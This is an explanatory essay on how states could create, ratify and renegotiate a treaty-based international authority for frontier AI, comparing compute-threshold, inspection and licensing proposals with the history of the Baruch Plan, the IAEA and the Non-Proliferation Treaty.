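# Design and renegotiation of international bodies for governing advanced AI

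## What an international AI authority is and how states become bound by one

An international AI authority would be a body that states create by treaty and give legal power over the most capable artificial intelligence systems. No such body exists. In September 2026, 22 leaders, from 20 states and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement published on the website of Finland's president. In it, they asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution for these systems. No leader of the United States or China signed it. Could states still create an authority, bring it into legal force, and later change its terms so that states that stayed out would join?

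Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a system that only reads X-rays, a frontier model may write software, answer legal questions and help to design a molecule. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build such models today. They train each model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Negotiators care about training compute because they have to define which systems a rule covers, and a company can estimate a model's training compute before building it but can observe the model's abilities only afterwards.

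### Why some governments want more than national rules

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives two reasons why national law may fall short. First, harm crosses borders. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital's computers in a third, and the third country gets little protection from regulating its own companies well. Second, a government that slows its own companies bears the whole burden and falls behind its rivals, while the danger from everyone else's systems remains. Each government may therefore refuse to go first even if it wants restraint.

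Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, doubts that a treaty is the remedy, because negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years in which the companies carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the European Union and the American government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty but a weaker one against having a treaty, because strict enforcement in Europe and America would not affect Chinese companies or remove the fear of falling behind.

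States can also govern AI internationally without creating a new institution. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes national rules with effects abroad, existing international law applied to AI as it stands, and existing bodies adapted to cover AI. The review focuses on new institutions, but it cautions that their proponents often underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend or adapt what they already have.

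### What sets an authority apart

An international AI authority has legal power over frontier AI. Its member states must carry out any decision within its remit, such as to refuse a company a licence or let inspectors into a data centre. Most of the bodies that people mention alongside it have no such power.

A forum brings governments together to talk. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and online. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he announced afterwards that all had made commitments on independent assessment of the most advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents and the responsibility of developers. The French presidency issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) as a press release the same evening.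 A meeting like this can produce promises, but it has no power to enforce them after it ends.

A scientific panel establishes what experts know and leaves governments to decide how to respond. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model. The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a brief on the risk of losing human control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

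Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical rules that companies may adopt and that national laws may later require. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early work on AI standards, with little oversight to support it. In a joint development project, states pool money and researchers to build something, as European states do for particle physics at CERN. Such a project governs only its own laboratory.

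Supporters of an authority most readily cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the comparison, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). One organisation can do several of these jobs. The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues sketch would set standards, as a standards body does, but would also help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

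### The life of a treaty

An international authority gets its power from states that agree to a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the states must intend to create legal rights and duties; the leaders' call of September 2026 creates none. The Guide also describes the basic rules of treaty law as long-standing custom that the Convention wrote down, so their force does not depend on the Convention alone.

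Suppose sixty states meet to negotiate a treaty founding an AI authority. The treaty's central rule is that nobody in a member state may use more than a fixed amount of compute to train a model without the authority's licence.

Once the negotiators have a draft, they adopt it, which settles the wording but does not yet require any state to license anything. By default, the Convention requires every state taking part in the drafting to agree. At an international conference, though, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Forty of the sixty states could therefore adopt the text even if the United States and China voted against it.

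Signature comes next. Most multilateral treaties provide for signature subject to ratification, and a state that signs on those terms declares its intention to proceed but does not become a party, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains. Until it ratifies, or makes clear that it will not, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory that rushed to finish a giant training run before the licence rule took effect might be in breach of that duty, though it could dispute this.

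Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. People also use the word for the vote in a national parliament. The country's constitution may require that vote, but the vote has no international effect until the government deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Signatories generally face no deadline to ratify. A state that never signed can join in one step, called accession, with the same legal effect.

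Governments can use the time between signing and ratifying a treaty to pass the laws they will need to carry it out. This is important for AI because a treaty places duties on states, while companies train the AI systems. A licensing rule in the treaty will usually bind a company only when the state with jurisdiction over it writes the rule into its own law.

A treaty starts to bind states when it enters into force. If the text sets no condition, this happens only when all the negotiating states have consented. Most treaties among many states instead require a set number of states to consent, and some also require particular states to be among them. With a threshold of forty ratifications, the invented treaty would bind the first forty states on the day it entered into force and each later state as it joined. If the forty had to include the United States and China, either could keep the treaty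 from ever entering into force. Once the treaty is in force, each consenting state is a party, meaning a state legally bound by it.

States that want to act quickly can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. They did this in 1994 with an agreement on the International Seabed Authority, the body that governs mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Unless the states have arranged otherwise, a government that wants to stop applying a treaty provisionally need only notify the others that it does not intend to become a party.

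A state that accepts most of a treaty but dislikes one clause can attach a reservation when it signs or ratifies. A reservation is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of that clause for the state making it. For example, a state might accept the licence rule except for military models. The Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose, and a military exemption could well be incompatible. If the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation's competent organ must also accept the reservation, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The reservation also limits the other parties' obligations to the reserving state under that clause to the same extent.

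An amendment is meant to change a treaty's terms for all the parties, but under the Convention's default rule, in article 40, it does not bind a party that refuses it. If the parties agreed to lower the licence threshold because smaller models had become dangerous, and one party refused, the old threshold would still apply to that party and to its dealings with all the others. An authority would find it awkward to administer two thresholds at once. The *Treaty Reference Guide* says that an amendment needs the consent of all the parties unless the treaty has special provisions, but the Convention allows the willing parties to amend the treaty among themselves. Article 40 applies only where the treaty has no amendment rule of its own, so the drafters have a strong reason to write one.

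A state can likewise withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision for withdrawal, a state has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Under the Convention, a state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Rapid progress in AI would be weak grounds for withdrawal, since the parties would have foreseen it.

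### Consent, and whose consent matters

Every step above rests on the principle in article 34 of the Vienna Convention that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an outside state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing, and article 40 applies the same principle to amendments. The only exception is that a treaty rule can bind outside states if it becomes customary law. States that are parties to a treaty must perform it in good faith and cannot use their own national law to justify failing to do so.

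Counting members is therefore a bad way to judge an AI treaty. Suppose 150 states ratify the licensing treaty, but the two states whose companies can train models above the threshold do not. Nobody in the 150 states had the computers to train such a model, so joining changes nothing they do. The other two states carry on as before, and the risk to everyone stays the same. The treaty has broad participation, meaning that most of the world's states are members. But it has no depth, which is the extent to which an agreement makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it.

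The agreement cannot achieve its purpose without the two absent states, however many others join. If only those two ratified it, every training run above the threshold would need a licence from the first day.

That small treaty would soon become insufficient. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost ten million in four years, which many more companies and governments could afford. The number of pivotal states for a given dangerous ability therefore grows, and broad participation, which made no difference in the first example, begins to matter.

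The list also depends on the agreement's purpose. An authority that controlled the supply of advanced chips would need the states whose companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting such exports to China in 2023.

### The five premises

The claim that states could found an AI authority and later improve its terms until the holdouts join depends on all five of its premises.

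1. States can give an AI authority powers that are strong enough to reduce the danger and that the governments subject to them will still accept.
2. The pivotal states gain more by joining than from their outside option, which is what they can get by staying out or leaving.
3. Those states can ratify the treaty, so that it enters into force with them inside it.
4. If the first terms keep some pivotal states out, the parties can later change the terms so that those states join.
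5. The parties keep to the changed bargain even when power has shifted and some of them have both a reason to break it and the strength to do so.

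## The powers proposed for an AI authority

The first of the five premises concerns the authority's powers. Since 2023, researchers have proposed bodies ranging from a panel that publishes reports to an organisation whose members could bomb a data centre. A hypothetical case helps to compare these proposals. A company plans to train a model using 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Other governments think the model will be dangerous, but the company's government wants the project to go ahead.

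Most of the proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which special rules apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP among the proposals that give a number, and the invented run would exceed all of them. Training compute is a convenient measure because it depends on specialised chips from a few suppliers, and governments can count and withhold those chips.

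### Bodies that advise, set standards or certify

In 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to agree on what the technology can do and how dangerous it is. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and models they need to study safety. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards.

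The company could ignore all four. The Commission might report that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Governance Organization might announce that the country's rules fell below the standard, but the run would continue. Advice may still make stronger measures easier to adopt later. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue that governments needed a shared scientific understanding before they could make progress on climate change and biodiversity.

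Trager and colleagues added a penalty the same year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the scheme, an International AI Organisation would certify states that comply with international standards. To qualify, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The organisation would not need to deal with the company in the example. It would check whether the national regulator had required a licence for the run, and if not, it could refuse or withdraw the country's certificate. Certified states would then restrict imports of the company's products, and the company would lose foreign customers.

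The effect of refusing to trade with uncertified states depends on which states are uncertified. A small country would suffer badly if the large AI producers refused to trade with it, but if the United States or China were uncertified, the other states would have to give up models that they might be unable to replace. The scheme works best once the leading producers have joined, so the threat of losing trade does little to explain why they would join. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a company training a model for its country's army would be exempt.

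Some researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, think even this is too ambitious. They expect rivalry between states and slow ratification to block new treaties for years, and would rather strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary promises. Under that approach nobody could stop the company, though a widely shared norm against such runs might make its government hesitate.

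### What inspection requires

Verification means checking that parties do what the agreement requires. An authority that could only inspect would still be somewhat useful in the invented case. If the company's government claimed that the model had taken 10²³ FLOP to train, inspectors could show that it had taken a thousand times as much, and other governments could decide how to respond.

Each government must declare its large data centres and the chips inside them, which gives inspectors a list to start from. Since a government could leave a site off the list, inspectors also check it against sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and they track new chips from the factory to the data centre. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute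 (MIRI) in California consider this feasible. They point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML builds a type of machine essential for making these processors. China is developing its own supply chain, which would need separate monitoring.

Inspectors at a declared site have to work out what the chips are doing. Many will be running existing models for customers, which most proposals allow. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a finished model does, so inspectors can measure the traffic or require connections too slow for training. They can also measure power and heat, read the operator's records, and repeat some of the recorded work to see whether the results match. To do this, the authority needs a right of entry, expert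 staff and access to records that companies normally keep secret.

Hidden sites are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. If someone reports a suspicious building, the authority needs the right to inspect it at short notice. Arms-control treaties call this a challenge inspection.

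Chips may one day report their own use reliably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop a version that could withstand capable states that feared being caught. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously, or the chips would have to stay off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does comparable work at more than 700 nuclear facilities, uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras as well as inspectors.

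### Audits and a power to pause

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional" treaty, under which companies could train models above a threshold unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. Evaluators from these institutes or other public bodies would examine each model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud providers, which rent computers to AI companies, would report how much computing power their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

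If an institute tested the company's half-trained model and concluded that it was too dangerous, the company's government would have a duty to halt the work. However, the proposal leaves enforcement to states and lists no penalty for one that refuses. Scholefield and colleagues explain that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the other institutes would have to recognise its results. This is also a weakness, because the institute judging the company could answer to the government that wanted the model. International inspectors would reduce the resulting suspicion, but the proposal treats them as optional.

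The institutes would also have to decide on weak evidence. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Decisions would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Governments could seldom justify a pause if they had to prove danger, while perhaps no company could at present prove that its system is safe. The conditional treaty puts most of the burden on the company, which must convince the institute that the risk is acceptable.

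### Limits on training for everyone

A fixed compute limit avoids arguments over test results, because a training run above it is illegal whatever the tests show. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would forbid anyone, including their armed forces, to develop or use a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed rules on matters such as security and outside audits.

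This rule is severe, but few institutions would support it. Each state would enforce the ban on its own territory and report its own concentrations of advanced chips. The parties would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency and admitting independent investigators. If the invented company's government had ratified the treaty and then let the run proceed, the other parties could consult it and report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Any two ratifications would bring the treaty into force, even if neither state had a large data centre.

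Other proposals exempt one international laboratory, a form of joint development. Scholefield and colleagues report that Tolga Bilge's treaty blueprint would reserve training runs above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The conditional treaty has no such exemption.

Scher and colleagues have drafted fifteen articles to set up the institution that Miotti left for later. They believe that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

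Articles I and II define terms and prohibit parties from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances towards it. Nobody can say when work reaches that point, so the draft limits training compute instead, with the same upper limit as Miotti's, 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, compared with Miotti's lower threshold of 10²¹. The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Companies have published many of those models and cannot recall them, but governments can still prevent large modifications. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had exceeded 10²⁵ two years earlier.

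Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a staff called the Coalition Technical Body. The two governments must agree on every positive decision, and either can veto what the staff decide. Other states may join the Council later. The draft has no express procedure for admitting them, but the consensus rule implies that either founder could keep a newcomer out. The head of the staff can change the training limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

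Under Article IV, a company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code and give the staff supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing. The company may use only techniques on an approved list, and the staff can order a pause if the model begins to look dangerous. The staff can authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

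Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each party must place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies can still own their chips and use them remotely. Chip factories must accept monitoring or stop producing AI chips. Parties will normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, which gives those states a reason to join. If inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, its owner must turn it off.

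Under Articles VIII and IX, the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. A party may not fund, publish or teach any research the staff class as prohibited. Narrow work such as drug discovery remains allowed. Each state must have an agency that penalises violations, while American and Chinese officials may interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Miotti's treaty has no comparable provisions on research.

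Articles X and XI cover suspected cheating. Whistleblowers receive protection and a right to asylum. Any party can request a challenge inspection, and if the Council agrees, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can respond to a violation by demanding extra monitoring, requiring a state to give up hardware or calling for sanctions. Under Article XII, the most far-reaching proposal here, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage or destroy the equipment as a last resort, even in a country that never joined. The Council reviews each such action. Article XIII lets the staff test new models to judge whether the limits are still low enough, and the last two articles govern amendment and withdrawal.

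The invented company's run is a hundred times over the limit, but the consequences depend on where the company is. If it is in a smaller member state, the Council can require that state to surrender the chips and can call for sanctions, with force in reserve. If it is in the United States, the American government can block both a challenge inspection and, apparently, any finding that it broke the rules. China could then rely only on its own intelligence services and on Article XII, which lets it act without the Council's prior permission. The parties also promise not to treat a proportionate attack under that article as a provocation, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after a strike on its own soil.

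Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was willing to accept such an agreement in 2025. MIRI suggests reaching it in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips within their borders. Next they would set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing inspection methods together.

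### Ageing limits, exposed secrets and capture

A compute threshold becomes less useful as engineers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what initially took 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's original upper limit. Sixteen H100s, a cluster too small to be monitored under the draft, can perform a run of that size in about a week.

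An authority could respond by repeatedly lowering the threshold. Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest one as often as every couple of months. But the lower the limit goes, the smaller the clusters that inspectors must find, until they would be looking for ordinary home computers. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. A small group working on a different kind of AI with common hardware would be much harder to detect. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

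Scholefield and colleagues rely less on the threshold, because they use it only to select models for testing and would let the institutes add other measures. Their treaty could still work with a somewhat outdated threshold, provided that the tests are good and dangerous models still exceed it. Either way, a threshold gives states time, and how much depends mainly on whether they can slow the research. That becomes harder the longer they wait, because once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also have to monitor what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues warn may prove impossible.

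Governments may object more strongly to the inspectors, because a developer's training code is what a competitor would most like to copy, and military and intelligence agencies have data centres well above the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues propose several safeguards. Inspectors can examine data at the site but may not remove it or any storage device. Sensitive facilities can have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The state under suspicion must approve the individual inspectors for a challenge inspection.

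Those safeguards protect a company from the public and from most governments, but offer little protection from the two governments on the Council. Article X requires the staff to pass everything they receive or produce, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian company would thus be reporting its training methods to the governments of its two strongest foreign competitors. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. This would protect secrets better, but the United States and China would have to trust the agency's judgement, and Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on making their own.

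A body with this much power could also fall under the control of a few governments, or help them control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central data centres and the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, since it might leave the most powerful technology, a controllable superintelligence, in the hands of ten people or fewer. They also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states. If one accepts their view of superintelligence, their argument supports having some authority rather than none, but it does not show that a Council of two would be safe, since states outside the Council would live under limits they had no vote on.

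The draft on the website for If Anyone Builds It spreads power more widely. It proposes a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, so other states could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over its government's objection. This makes the authority stronger against the two states that matter most, but also gives both a reason to refuse it.

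## Nuclear energy: an authority refused in 1946 and a weaker one accepted in 1957

In 1946 the United States offered to hand over its atomic industry to an international authority stronger than most that researchers now propose for AI. The Soviet Union rejected the offer. Eleven years later both countries joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had far less power and required neither country to give up anything.

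### A plan to own the dangerous part

The American offer grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Five consultants wrote it for the State Department in about seven weeks: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. They began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded that inspection alone would fail.

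The main difficulty for inspectors was that making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb follow the same steps most of the way. Inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with a product it was allowed to make. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 of them, and they would have to check people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want the job, and those who took it could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Governments would also still be competing in a technology that they could quickly turn to war, and each would have a motive to cheat first because it suspected the others of cheating.

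The consultants therefore wanted to end the competition. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, while governments and companies could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because merely running such a plant would be a violation for anyone else, whatever their intentions. The Authority would also do its own research, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. The plan was conceivable because, as far as physicists then knew, nobody could produce atomic energy on a useful scale without uranium.

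The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. A government could still seize the ones on its own soil, but other governments would see it happen and would have plants of their own to respond with.

The United States would give up its lead in stages. The Authority would first survey and control raw materials everywhere, and would take over American plants and bombs later. Barnard and colleagues left it to the American government to decide when to stop making bombs. They also pointed out that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the existing plants would still be on American territory and the United States would still be ahead. This made the plan easier to defend in Washington, but it also gave Moscow good reason to dislike it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb and had only promised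 to give it up.

Bernard Baruch, the financier chosen by the American government to present its plan, put his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and the stages, and added penalties for violations. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against a state. Baruch wanted them to give up that veto where a state had broken its promises about atomic weapons, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. According to the text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy, but only once the system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

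Delegates received the speech warmly, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many privately called the veto clause unrealistic. They were probably right, because punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb would have meant war or the threat of war, and no voting rule could make that much easier. The clause added little to the Authority's real strength and gave the Soviet government its best argument against the plan.

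### The Soviet answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a *Draft international convention* (1946) that reversed the order of steps. States would first outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

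Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he argued that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control, and he wanted to leave any sanctions to the Security Council, where his government had a veto. Each side's plan thus required the other to take the first risk.

The Commission approved the American plan in principle on 20 December. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that ten members voted for it, Poland abstained and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion. On 30 December the Commission adopted its full report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled Gromyko's objections home that evening. He said that the report failed to place the control system within the Security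 Council's framework, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first.

Baruch had won the vote, but the next two stages required unanimity, as Time magazine pointed out that week. Of the ten governments that supported him, only his own could make a bomb. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in 1948. In a later debate, according to the United Nations record, a delegate complained that the Soviet Union kept bringing back its 1946 proposals. By then the dispute hardly mattered, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in August 1949.

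### Could another design have succeeded?

Historians disagree about whether a better plan would have changed the outcome. There is a strong case that it would not have. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the talks a debate in name only, in which neither side moved for six months. The Americans feared Soviet troops in Europe and were bringing their own soldiers home, so they would not give up the bomb. They also kept making more bombs. A history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium, describes the plant running at full output throughout the talks, while the Soviet Union pressed ahead with its own programme.

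Soviet documents suggest the same. The introduction to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paying close attention to their position at the United Nations without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered, dropping the veto clause would have made no difference. The documents do not quite establish that he did, since a leader who expected no acceptable offer might have acted the same way as one who would have refused any offer.

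Other historians give more weight to how the Americans handled it. A study of the years 1943 to 1951, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, finds that international control briefly won wide support, even from sceptics, but that muddled policymaking, secrecy and worries about security weakened this support. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, notes that people came to see the quarrel as both a cause and a consequence of the Cold War. To the extent that it was a cause, a more generous plan might have helped, but nobody tried one. The record shows only that two rivals who already distrusted each other refused a strong authority when one had the weapon and the other was a few years from getting it.

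### An agency that offered help first

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. That December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that states share nuclear materials and expertise widely for peaceful use, in return for promises not to use them for weapons. This was almost the reverse of Baruch's plan, which would have gathered both in one international body.

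Seventy countries signed the IAEA's Statute on 26 October 1956, according to Hansard (1957), the record of the British parliament. Under the Statute, the Agency aims to speed up atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity". A member that wants a research reactor can ask the Agency to help it get the fuel, equipment or finance. In return, the member promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts inspection of that project.

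These inspections, called safeguards, are quite strong where they apply. The Agency can examine the design of a reactor, require records and send inspectors who have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. If inspectors find a violation, the Board of Governors reports it to all the members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off help and ask for the Agency's materials back. Agency staff may not disclose industrial secrets. MIRI's draft AI treaty, which sends unfiltered reports to Washington and Beijing, does not give other countries this protection.

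But the Statute lets the Agency inspect only its own projects, arrangements whose parties ask for safeguards, and activities that a state volunteers. A government could join, build a reactor without outside help and never be inspected. The nuclear powers could keep making bombs. The consultants of 1946 had rejected inspection as too weak even if it covered every country, and the Agency began with much narrower inspection powers.

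The founders took more care over which states had to join. The Statute would enter into force once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so no single government could block it. The Soviet Union ratified on 8 April 1957. By 16 July more than eighteen states had ratified, according to the United Nations treaty series, but the Soviet Union was still the only one of the five. The Statute took effect on 29 July, when the other four deposited their ratifications.

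The strongest states also received seats on the Board of Governors, which supervises the Agency's work. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, elects another 22. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 designated seats out of 35. The Statute assigns these seats by ability and does not name countries, so a state that becomes a nuclear power can gain one without an amendment. No member of the Board has a veto, and the Board decides most questions by simple majority. The nuclear powers could accept this because the Board had no power over their weapons.

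### How the Agency gained power

In its first years, the Agency mostly inspected nuclear exports. A country selling a reactor would require the buyer to accept safeguards, which the Agency applied to the reactor, its fuel and any material made with it. The safeguards did not cover anything else in the buyer's country.

The larger change came from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which entered into force in 1970. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and John F. Kennedy had warned in 1960 that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might soon be able to do the same. The treaty divides its parties into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the Agency apply safeguards to all nuclear material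 in their peaceful activities. In exchange, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and a claim to assistance with it.

This greatly extended the Agency's reach without changing its Statute, which since 1957 had allowed the Agency to inspect any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. The new treaty eventually obliged more than a hundred governments to request inspection.

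About 190 states now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three are generally understood to have nuclear weapons. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The next weakness emerged in Iraq, which was a party to the treaty and received regular visits from Agency inspectors. They checked the material Iraq had declared, but it was pursuing a bomb with equipment and sites it had not declared. The outside world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered the programme dismantled.

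In 1997 the Agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must report on its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors had mainly checked that a state's accounts were correct. Under the Protocol they can also look for undeclared work, by visiting more places at short notice and taking environmental samples that may contain traces of it.

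The Protocol is voluntary, and by the end of 2024 it was in force in about 140 states. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed it. Iran, one of the countries where other governments most wanted it in force, signed in 2003 but did not ratify.

### Starting shallow and deepening later

The case suggests that states will accept a weak body first and strengthen it after something frightens them. It supports some of the five premises behind a renegotiated AI authority much better than others.

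States did not accept an international nuclear authority with strong powers in 1946, but they accepted one with weak powers in 1957. From 1970 most states accepted strong inspection, but only as part of a bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Those five gave up little and gained a limit on the number of their nuclear rivals. Many of the other states benefited from the promise that their neighbours would also go without the bomb, and from help with reactors. The treaty entered into force without France and China, which joined only in 1992.

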